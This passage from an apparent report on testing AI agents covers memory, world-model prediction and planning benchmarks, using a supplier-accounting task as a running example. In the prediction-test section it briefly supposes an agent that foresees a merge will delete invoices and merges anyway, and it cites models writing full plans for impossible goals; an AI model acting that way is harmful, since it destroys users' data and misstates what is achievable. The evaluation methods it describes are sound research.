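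A second Pokémon experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a note. To cross Mt. Moon, the player enters a cave in the west and leaves it in the east. Claude used a building near the entrance as a landmark but wrote in its notes that it was on the eastern side. Three times, it left the building, acted as if it had already crossed the mountain, and dropped off a one-way ledge that led back the way it had come. It then walked back to the previous town without reaching Cerulean City, which is beyond the cave. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes, and the model compared them with the session log and corrected the mistake. With the corrected notes, Claude returned to the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

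This is a single case, and chance affects how any run turns out, but the mechanism is easy to follow in the log. Each new attempt started from the false belief recorded in the note, so trying again could not help. A reader can find the error in the log because it preserved what Claude had seen before writing the note.

In the last of these experiments, Claude built a wiki from documents it had not written. Anthropic used about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. They totalled about 420 million tokens, far too many for a context window. Agents running on Opus 5 wrote and revised the wiki over 128 sessions. A model then answered 25 questions and was scored on the share of set criteria its answers met. Its score with the wiki alone rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after all 128. With both the wiki and search, it scored 61%. With search alone,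 it scored 53% according to Qubit and 54% according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*.

An improvement of seven or eight percentage points amounts to about two questions out of 25. The advantage was larger on questions about company mergers that required several sources. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that a model with its own wiki answered 87% of these correctly, compared with 73% with direct search. The wiki did not clearly help on a task where a single document usually contained the answer. These results suggest that organising documents in advance helps when an answer depends on connecting them.

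The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, but building it used tokens too. Reading every document just once would take 420 million tokens, as many as the wiki would save over 21,000 questions. A firm with three spreadsheets and three days of work would probably do better to search its records directly.

### When agents choose what to keep

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) is much less favourable to the memory built into harnesses. The benchmark used puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. Each of 25 rules came up eight times, with gaps between appearances and a new grid every time, so the agent could reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. The agent could ask for examples. It lost one point for each example and each wrong answer, and the full budget of 16 points for an unsolved puzzle.

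After these 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze the agent's memory and tested it on new grids for the same rules. They compared its costs with those of the same agent after wiping its memory before every puzzle. If $U_0$ is the average cost with a wiped memory and $U$ the cost with the memory in place, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

A score of 0 means that the memory produced no savings, and 1 means that the agent solved every puzzle without incurring any penalty for examples or mistakes. The researchers ran two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash, in a harness called prime-agent, and ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent and two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw. A simple baseline for the two smaller models was a program with no memory of its own that replayed every example it had already obtained.

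| What carries over between puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed examples only | 0.37 | 0.44 | not shown |
| Whatever the harness normally keeps | −0.01 | 0.25 | no measurable saving |
| Whatever the agent keeps when told to save freely | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| A checked program for each rule, as instructed | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.72 |

Although the harnesses told the agents that puzzles would return with new grids and that using examples would lose them points, the harnesses' default use of memory saved little or nothing. Telling the agents to save freely produced a clear gain for GPT-6 Luna only in prime-agent. The instruction that worked was much more specific, telling the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and run it when the puzzle returned.

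The stored files show what went wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed it only six entries each time and chose them before the puzzle was known, so the right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns. With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent kept no entries for later sessions because the agent never marked any as global. Hermes-agent loaded its saved skills every time, but they contained general advice that did not reduce costs. Openclaw never moved anything into long-term memory.

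Qwen3.5-9B saved nothing even with the full instructions. Lenton and colleagues therefore gave it notes and programs written by GLM-5.3 Flash, which had followed the same instructions. Qwen saved only 0.01 with the notes alone, but 0.34 when it also had instructions for using them. A tester who supplies good notes and sees no improvement should check whether the agent knows how to use them before ruling out memory as the problem.

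The results seem to conflict with Anthropic's. Qubit reports that the more advanced Claude models did better when researchers told them only that they could write notes for later tasks and let them decide what to write. But the models and tasks were different. The Claude models received correct solutions on CL-Bench, and most Continual-ARC runs used fairly small models on abstract puzzles. Lenton and colleagues say that stronger models may do better. Both groups have a stake in the results, since Anthropic sells Claude and the lead author of Continual-ARC works for a company that builds agent systems. A buyer can't infer from either result how a particular model will take notes in a particular harness.

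### Outdated and unused memories

The rules in Continual-ARC never change, whereas the supplier task includes a bookkeeper who edits records while the agent works. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 once facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The first agent's memory would keep an old bank account alongside the new one, and the agent might act on either. An agent with no memory has to look up the current account or do without it.

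*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated memory even when the current context contains the right answer. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios to test whether a model notices that a fact is out of date, whether it rejects a question that assumes the old fact, and whether it acts on the new one without a reminder. In May 2026, the best model evaluated scored 55.2% overall. Models had particular trouble when a change to one fact made a related memory wrong. For example, if Harlow Printing moves to another country, its tax number probably changes too, even if no message mentions it.

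Agents also ignore correct memories. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the right value in 55 of the harder test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed this rate. Even with a clean transcript of everything that had happened, agents ignored up to half of the facts in it when a task depended on several of them.

The same study found that a more capable component can let in more errors. When the researchers added outdated records, a language model that extracted facts from them accepted some that a simpler program had rejected for not fitting its fixed patterns. The experiments were small, and the effect on that memory system was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A firm that replaces a rigid import form with a language model should still test how the model handles bad records.

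### Do external notes count as long-term memory?

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, rates AI systems on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence. It gave GPT-5 a score of 0% for long-term memory storage, meaning the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. GPT-5 stored nothing from a conversation in its weights. The paper treated large context windows as a workaround for this lack, and one could object to external notes on the same grounds.

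For many practical purposes, the objection doesn't matter. The CL-Bench agents answered later questions better because of earlier ones, although their weights stayed the same. Lenton and colleagues report that a harness that kept notes between runs mastered the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of interactive puzzles, though nobody has tested it on other games. If the supplier agent reads on Wednesday that the two Harlow companies are separate and acts correctly, the bookkeeper has no reason to care where the information was stored.

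People also expect experience to improve performance on tasks they haven't met before. Continual-ARC tested this with 100 new puzzles built from the same basic operations as the old ones. Changing a model's weights improved performance on them, but none of the harness memories helped measurably, even those full of checked programs. So far, external notes have worked far better for storing facts and procedures than for building general skill. The 0% for GPT-5 is poor evidence against a current agent with a good notes folder, and that agent's success does not show that the model can store anything by itself.

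### A memory test for the supplier task

The central comparison is between an agent with its normal memory and an identical one whose memory the tester wipes between sessions. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends it because an agent can complete nearly all its tasks without learning anything from them. He suggests tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. For the supplier task, the test could run as follows:

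1. On the first day, both agents process the same 40 suppliers. They meet several things worth remembering, such as the fact that the system rejects tax numbers with spaces, or the bookkeeper's answer about Harlow.
2. The tester saves a copy of the accounts and starts a new session for each agent. For one of them, the tester also deletes all notes, summaries, search indexes and working files.
3. On the second day, the old problems return in a new form. Other suppliers have spaces in their tax numbers, and a new invoice names only "Harlow". A saved answer won't fit, but the lesson behind it will.
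4. The tester changes some facts between the sessions. One supplier has a new bank account, and the new system now requires a country code that it did not require before.
5. The tester compares correct results, commands, tokens and questions to the bookkeeper. The cost of writing and revising notes counts towards the total.

Both agents must start the second day with the same accounts, because even an agent with a wiped memory can search the new accounting system to see which suppliers are done. If wiping makes little difference, the agent may have stored nothing useful, or it may be able to find what it needs in the accounts. Adding a third agent that receives the full log of the first day, if it fits in the context window, shows whether the notes work better than the whole log would.

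Evaluators should report results for changed and unchanged facts separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent with memory handles 38 of 40 unchanged items correctly and the wiped agent handles 37. On 40 changed items, the agent with memory gets 24 right and the wiped agent gets 36. Memory then raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on unchanged items and lowers it by 30 on changed ones. It lowers overall accuracy once more than about 8% of the facts have changed, since $2.5(1-c) = 30c$ gives $c \approx 0.077$. Memory may still save enough commands to be worth using for stable facts, such as the format of a tax number, while the agent looks up bank details each time.

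When memory fails to help, the logs and the stored files usually narrow down the cause.

| Failure | What the tester finds | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Monday's log contains the fact, but no note, summary or index does | Add a correct note to the folder and rerun the session |
| Not found | A correct note exists but never enters the context window | Put the note directly into the context |
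| Stale | The note was correct when the agent wrote it, but the accounts have since changed | Update the note and see whether the error disappears |
| False | The note contradicts the log of the session in which the agent wrote it | Correct the note from the log and rerun |
| Ignored | A correct note is in the context, but the agent's next action contradicts it | Ask about the fact directly, then repeat it just before the relevant step |

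One error can hide another. For a fact that has not changed, the probability that memory leads to the right action is a product:

$$P(\text{right action}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{found})$$

If an agent stores 90% of the facts it needs, finds half of those and uses 55% of what it finds, memory leads to the right action about 25% of the time. Perfect storage would raise this to only 27.5%, while perfect retrieval would raise it to 49.5%. The tester can estimate each rate by counting the facts that reach each stage.

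A tester should count a memory as ignored only when the agent acts against a note that is still correct, not when it checks the accounts before relying on the note. Checking a bank account number before a payment takes an extra command and can prevent an expensive mistake.

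## Testing whether a model can predict what its actions will do

An agent can look up a bank account number repeatedly because looking changes nothing. But it can't safely press a "Merge suppliers" button just to find out what it does, since that may permanently delete invoices. To predict the result before pressing the button, the agent needs a world model. People disagree about whether a capable agent must have one, whether today's language models do, and whether adding one makes an agent better. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one doesn't settle the others.

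Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" loosely, applying it to video generators, learned simulators and even models that choose actions. Zhu separates three kinds of prediction. A policy predicts which action to take, a forward dynamics model predicts what an action will lead to, and an inverse dynamics model infers which action explains an observed change. In the supplier task, a policy chooses "Merge" for a duplicate, a forward model predicts that the invoices will move, and an inverse model infers from moved invoices that somebody has merged two records. Ordinary text contains examples of all three, so a model trained to predict text may learn all three, though not necessarily equally well. An agent may therefore choose the right action but predict its effect poorly.

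### Why a capable agent has to know its environment

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. An agent that searches for a supplier whenever it's unsure a save worked follows this advice. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve many different goals over many steps must have learned how its environment responds to actions, so reacting isn't enough.

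The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the probabilities governing it stay the same over time, and that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of subgoals in its longest series. The agent's failure rate, $\delta$, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent could achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

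Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from the agent's choices between two options. If an observer wants to know how often "Save" works in the new accounting system, the observer can give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can begin with action A and then have at most $k$ of the next 50 saves succeed, or begin with action B and have more than $k$ succeed. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two, and a competent agent picks the one more likely to succeed. When $k$ is small, it should begin with B. As the observer raises $k$, the agent switches to A near the middle of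 the range of likely results. If it switches at about 45, the observer can estimate that saves succeed about 90% of the time, even though the agent never stated a probability.

The bound gives these maximum errors for some example values:

| True probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth 51 | Depth 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

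Making the goals ten times deeper cuts the permitted error to about a third. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must still have a fairly accurate model. In the last row, however, the permitted error at depth 51 is twice the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard while treating a 1% risk as no risk. If one merge in a hundred destroys an invoice history, a good general record doesn't show that the agent knows about that risk.

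Agents whose goals all concern the next step need no world model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal for any transition probability, so that probability can't be inferred from its choices. A chat reply is a one-step task in the formalism of the first section, so success at such tasks doesn't guarantee that a language model has learned a world model.

Few real agents meet a standard that covers every goal of a given depth. Richens and colleagues tested agents that did not meet it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

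### What the theorem leaves open

A supplier agent sees one page at a time, and may act differently when it meets the same page again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of an either-or goal already reaches half the best possible success rate, and we can learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 at depth 51, and from 0.033 to about 0.046 at depth 501.

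The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent because, as Cifuentes explains, the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states themselves. An agent can achieve these goals by acting at random for long enough, though it may not notice when it has, and it needs its knowledge of the environment only for the first choice. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden states. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. These limits matter for the supplier agent, which has three days and needs to know when it has finished.

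The theorem also concerns the whole agent, however it was built. If a harness first tries every merge on a test copy of the accounts, the agent's knowledge of what merging does may come entirely from that copy.

A model may have knowledge in its weights that it can't consult. Richens and colleagues prove that the information exists in the agent's choices, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. An agent might always export the invoices before merging, which guards against losing them, and still answer incorrectly when asked what merging does.

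The most practical difficulty is that the theorem assumes the agent is competent. To measure $\delta$, a tester would need to know how well the best possible agent could do, which requires a good model of the environment. A supplier firm that already knew its agent could achieve dozens of subgoals in sequence would have little reason to ask about its world model. The theorem gives a reason to expect predictive knowledge in agents that succeed at long and varied tasks, but a tester still has to measure that knowledge in the agent at hand.

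### Evidence from inside small networks

Some early evidence on whether language models have world models came from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the type behind most language models, on lists of moves from the game. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to continue games with moves that were almost always legal. The researchers then trained a second network to work out the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it got about 98% of squares right. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, Othello-GPT's moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board.

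Othello-GPT thus represented the present state and used that representation. Richens and colleagues distinguish this from a world model, which they define as a model that predicts how the state will change. In the supplier task, an agent could know exactly which records exist and still be wrong about what merging them would do.

Good predictions can also come from a faulty model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed possible turns. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from those proposals, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over other streets. When unexpected detours affected 1% of turns, one network often failed to recover from the unfamiliar positions, and its share of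 valid routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with orbital mechanics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' paths well, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The predicted forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

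These were small networks that learned a single subject, so the results can't show what a current general-purpose model has learned about accounting software. They do show why a tester should change the conditions, because ordinary journeys would never have revealed that the map was missing.

### How well general models predict real tools

A more direct test is to show a model an action and have it write what the software will return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), published in June by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, includes a benchmark of 2,170 such cases taken from agents' real sessions with command lines, websites, phone apps and other tools. Another language model compares each prediction with the real output and scores its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

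OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 57.8, although neither had received Qwen's special training in prediction. That training raised the score of Qwen's largest model from 54.7 to 58.7, but a lead of less than half a point over GPT-5.4 means little. The scores are not percentages of correct predictions. The differences between tools are more informative, with a best score of about 70 for calls to software tools and 38 for web searches. The low score for searches is unsurprising, since search results depend on what is on the web that day. The successors to all these models may do better.

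General-purpose models can therefore predict much of what tools will return. An agent in the middle of a task also has to know the current state before it can predict the next one, and some models seem to fail at that first step.

### Losing track before making a mistake

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested models in three simulated environments. In one, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers; in another, it finds its way through rooms with keys and switches; and in the third, it runs tools that depend on each other's outputs. After every action, the model updates a written description of the environment, and a program compares the description with the true state. Song and Cai varied the number of things to track and the number of conditions that had to hold before an action would work.

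In the task with rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with five things to track and never with 20 or more. Small independent errors would be unlikely to cause such a drop. If the agent's true success rate with five things were 97%, and 20 things required four times as many steps, the compounding formula would predict a success rate of $0.97^4$, or about 89%. However, Song and Cai found that the 40-step limit on the runs also affected success, so some of the decline could have come from running out of steps.

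Song and Cai also found that in 71% to 78% of the failed runs they analysed, the model's description of the environment became seriously wrong before the model attempted an impossible action, typically two steps before. The impossible action came first in at most 3% of runs. The detailed figures don't fit the two-step lead neatly. For GPT-4o-mini in the task with rooms and containers, the average description was still 73% correct two steps before the first impossible action. If half the runs had fallen below 50% by then and not recovered, the other half would have to average about 96%. The order of events is plausible, but two steps may be too precise as a warning time.

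The paper's abstract describes stronger models as failing at higher levels of difficulty. The measurements do not support this for the four models tested:

| Model | Number of things to track at which success collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 |

GPT-4o-mini lasted longer than the larger GPT-4o and than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is more than a year newer. These are small or old models in one particular harness, so the thresholds are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The collapse was also mainly in state tracking, as this report uses the term (a later section covers its theoretical limits). Even if a model represents the effects of merging accurately, it will predict the wrong result if it mistakenly treats the two Harlow companies as already merged.

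### What training in prediction adds

Developers can use predictions in training in two main ways. They can train a separate model to simulate an environment where an agent practises, or train the agent itself to predict what its actions will lead to.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, researchers trained a language model to simulate software, using more than ten million records of agents' interactions with it. They then trained agents in this simulator through reinforcement learning. On Tool Decathlon, a test that covers 32 software applications, practice in the simulator without instructions lowered an agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5. The Qwen team attributes the drop to the simulator's lack of information about the hidden state of the environment. When the researchers instructed the simulator how to respond at each turn, including which errors to introduce and which results to hold back, the score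 rose to 36.1. On MCPMark, another test of tool use, practice raised the score from 21.5 to 24.6 without instructions and to 33.8 with them. The instructions gave the simulator more information and also made the practice harder, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

Practising in a simulator can also be more useful than practising in the real environment. Qwen's researchers had an agent practise searching in invented worlds, so it couldn't answer from its training data. The simulated search engine showed only fragments of each answer, so the agent had to open full pages. This agent scored 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the real web, while an agent that had practised with a live search engine scored 45.6. The second agent had learned to open fewer pages because real search results often contained enough information.

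In the other approach, the same model learns to predict and to act. Qwen's researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict the output of single actions, then tested it on long tasks without further training. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, rose from 33.3 to 39.6. The share of correct predictions in the chain of thought it wrote before acting also rose, from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the original model wrongly predicted that a mail server would decide where to send a message before checking that the recipient existed, and it kept changing the wrong setting until it ran out of time. The trained model predicted the correct order and fixed the problem.

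Any extra training might have produced part of the improvement. On Claw-Eval, a test of everyday computer work, training in prediction raised the score of an internal version of the model from 53.6 to 64.9. The released version had scored 65.4 without this training, before the simulator experiments.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent on the rewards it earns and ignores most of what it observes along the way. They kept the rewards and also trained the agent to predict the next observation after each action. In the control condition, they shuffled the observations so that these no longer matched the actions. The table shows success rates for a model with 1.5 billion weights on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

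| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Rewards and matching observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Rewards and shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Rewards and matching observations, standard loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Shuffling removed most of the benefit, so the agent had gained mainly from learning which results follow from which actions. The last row shows how easily the method can fail. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The standard loss for a token that the model gave probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which corrects the model with a strength of $1-p$. The correction is strongest for tokens the model could not have foreseen, such as random product codes. Lu and colleagues instead used $1-p$ as the loss, which gives a correction of $p(1-p)$, a hundred times weaker for a token with probability 0.01.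 They also ignored tokens the model already predicted well enough.

The benefit on WebShop shrank as models grew, from 8 percentage points at 1.5 billion weights to 4 at 7 billion and 2.4 at 14 billion. It is an open question whether the much larger models that a firm would normally use would benefit at all. Small models that rarely earn a reward seem more likely to benefit. One with 3 billion weights went from 4% to 62% on WebShop, because predicting observations gave it something to learn from while it was still failing.

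### Giving an agent a predictor to consult

An agent can also consult a separate predictor while it works. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, pair a language model with a small network trained on observed changes in the environment. Before an action, each predicts which items will change. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of items, their agreement is

$$C = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

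If the language model predicts that a merge will change a supplier record and an invoice list, and the small network predicts those changes plus changes to a payment schedule and a tax record, their agreement is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Low agreement makes the language model reconsider. In tests on planning problems, this combination succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an agent that only revised its plan as it went.

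To save money, however, Song and Cai did most of those runs with a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini's choices, false predictions and responses to correction, instead of a language model. The result shows that the method could work if a real model responds to disagreement as the program does. A real model might ignore the warning, or give up a correct prediction when the small network wrongly disagrees with it.

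There is some evidence that agents make poor use of predictors. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes agents with access to a simulator that they could run before acting. Some used it less than 1% of the time, agents misused roughly 15% of the simulated outcomes, and access to the simulator sometimes made performance worse. A firm that gives its agent a test copy of the accounts should therefore check that the agent tries risky actions there and changes its mind when they go wrong. (Using predictions to compare whole plans is a form of search, which the next section covers.)

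### A prediction test for the supplier task

The supplier firm can test its agent's predictions by making the agent write them down before it acts. The tester needs a copy of the accounts that can be restored after each trial.

1. The harness asks the agent to describe the relevant records as they are now. This separates errors in state tracking from errors in prediction.
2. The tester corrects any mistakes in the description. The agent then names an action and predicts which records it will change, what the new values will be, whether an error will appear and whether the action can be undone.
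3. The harness stores the prediction before running the action, so the agent can't revise it afterwards.
4. A program compares the prediction with the accounts before and after. Amounts and bank details have to match exactly. The agent doesn't have to guess arbitrary details, such as the number of a new record or the time on a receipt.

Evaluators should count missed changes and invented ones separately. If a merge changes six items and the agent predicts four, three of them correctly, it has missed three changes and invented one. For an action that can destroy data, the missed changes matter more.

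When an outcome is uncertain, the agent should give a probability $q$ that it will occur. The tester can then calculate a Brier score, the average of $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 90 of 100 saves succeed, an agent that always answers "90%" scores 0.09 without knowing anything about individual saves. An agent that answers 95% before each successful save and 30% before each failed one scores about 0.011. Comparing an agent's score with the constant answer's score keeps the many routine saves from making its predictions look better than they are.

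The next step is to change the rules in the test copy. Otherwise, the agent may do well only because the system resembles others in its training data. In the example below, whose results are invented, the agent makes each prediction in a fresh session.

| Rule for merging two suppliers | What the agent has seen | Correct predictions out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices move to the remaining supplier | The normal help page | 38 |
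| The system deletes the invoices | A help page that states the new rule | 36 |
| The system deletes the invoices | No help page and no earlier merge | 2 |
| The system deletes the invoices | No help page, but the result of one earlier merge | 15 |

This agent can apply the normal rule, and also a different one that it has read. The score of 2 isn't a fault, because the agent had no information showing that the rule had changed. The score of 15 is more worrying, because the agent had observed invoices disappearing and usually still predicted that the next ones would survive. The firm could write unusual rules into the agent's instructions instead of relying on it to detect them.

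The taxi study suggests another variation. The tester can reach the same state by two routes, for example by importing a supplier under its correct name or creating it under a wrong name and then renaming it. If the system treats the two records identically, the agent's predictions should be the same for both. The tester can also prepare two suppliers that look alike on the main page, except that one has a locked invoice that blocks a merge. An agent that has opened both invoices should predict a different result for each merge.

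Finally, the tester should compare predictions with actions. If an agent correctly predicts that a merge will delete invoices and then merges anyway, it doesn't need a better world model. The tester should also repeat some runs without asking for predictions, because the request itself may make the agent more careful. If harmful merges are common in those runs but rare when the agent has to predict first, the model could predict the harm but didn't use that ability without being asked. The firm can then keep the request in the harness permanently.

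## Testing planning apart from knowledge and execution

Suppose the new accounting system accepts invoices only for approved suppliers, but approving a supplier locks its record, and locked records can't be merged. If an agent approves Harlow Printing to enter an invoice, it can no longer merge the supplier's duplicate record, even if it knows what merging does. To avoid this, it has to consider the merge before it approves the supplier. But an agent may do the steps in the right order without planning, because it took the order from a help page. It may also plan well and still fail because it carries out the plan badly. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether language models can plan, and much of the argument is about how to rule out these other explanations.

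### A problem with three blocks

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, took their definition from classical planning, a branch of AI research that builds search programs called planners. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action $a$ has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. If state $s$ meets the preconditions, the action leads to

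$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is reached and the final state satisfies the goal. A short program can check this regardless of how the plan was produced.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. Suppose C is on A, and B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions achieve it:

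| Action | Preconditions | The same action, renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, the hand is empty | vex k2 k7 |
| Put down C | The hand holds C | lom k2 |
| Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | dru k5 |
| Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | pag k5 k2 |
| Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | dru k7 |
| Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | pag k7 k5 |

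The two halves of the goal interfere with each other. If the hand puts B on C immediately, A is trapped at the bottom. If it frees A and puts it on B first, it can no longer move B onto C. Either way, the hand has to undo its own work, so a solver must consider both halves before the first move to avoid this.

Renaming every action, fact and block in a Blocksworld problem leaves its structure unchanged, so a planning program solves it just as easily. A language model's training data probably included many Blocksworld solutions, and the new names make them harder to recall. If the model solves the original problem but fails the renamed one, familiarity probably explains much of its success on the original.

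But renaming also makes a problem harder to read. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the symbols in a set of Blocksworld problems. The share of a language model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model attempted every problem, and the extra failures were malformed commands and actions whose preconditions didn't hold. A malformed command may be just a copying mistake, so testers should count malformed commands separately.

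### The claim that language models cannot plan

PlanBench has eight kinds of test, including finding a plan, checking one and revising one after an unexpected change. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) summarised two years of results on PlanBench's 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. When the names in the problems were changed, no model without reasoning training reached 5%. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when given a translation of the new names back into the old ones.

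Subbarao Kambhampati's group argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan by themselves but are useful for suggesting plans. It proposed pairing a model with an external verifier, a program that checks each suggestion against explicit rules. If the plan fails, the model tries again. Such a pair reached 82% on part of the Blocksworld set and 70% on a delivery problem. The verifier rejects every plan that breaks its rules, but it can't guarantee that the model will ever suggest a valid one.

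In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones, and 37.3% of those with random strings in place of the names. It solved 23.6% of larger plain problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem.

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals. It correctly identified 27 as impossible but wrote full plans for 54. An agent with this weakness could spend three days trying to merge records that cannot be merged.

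These results were inconsistent with the flat claim that models cannot plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) described o1-type models as significantly better at producing plans but still fallible, and continued to recommend a verifier.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) examined how reasoning models perform as problems grow. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, and a simulator that checked every move. It compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, taking 25 samples at each puzzle size and allowing up to 64,000 tokens.

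Reasoning helped on puzzles of moderate size, but beyond a certain size every model failed almost every time. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. The best-known result concerns the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and giving them the algorithm did not help.

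Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were reaching their output length limits. At ten tokens per move, however, a solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit, and one for eight disks needs about 2,600. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut long answers short, as some outputs contain explicit statements to that effect. Shortened answers can't explain wrong moves early in an answer. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

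In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi only because of output limits. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for just a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks, so output limits do not explain the failure.

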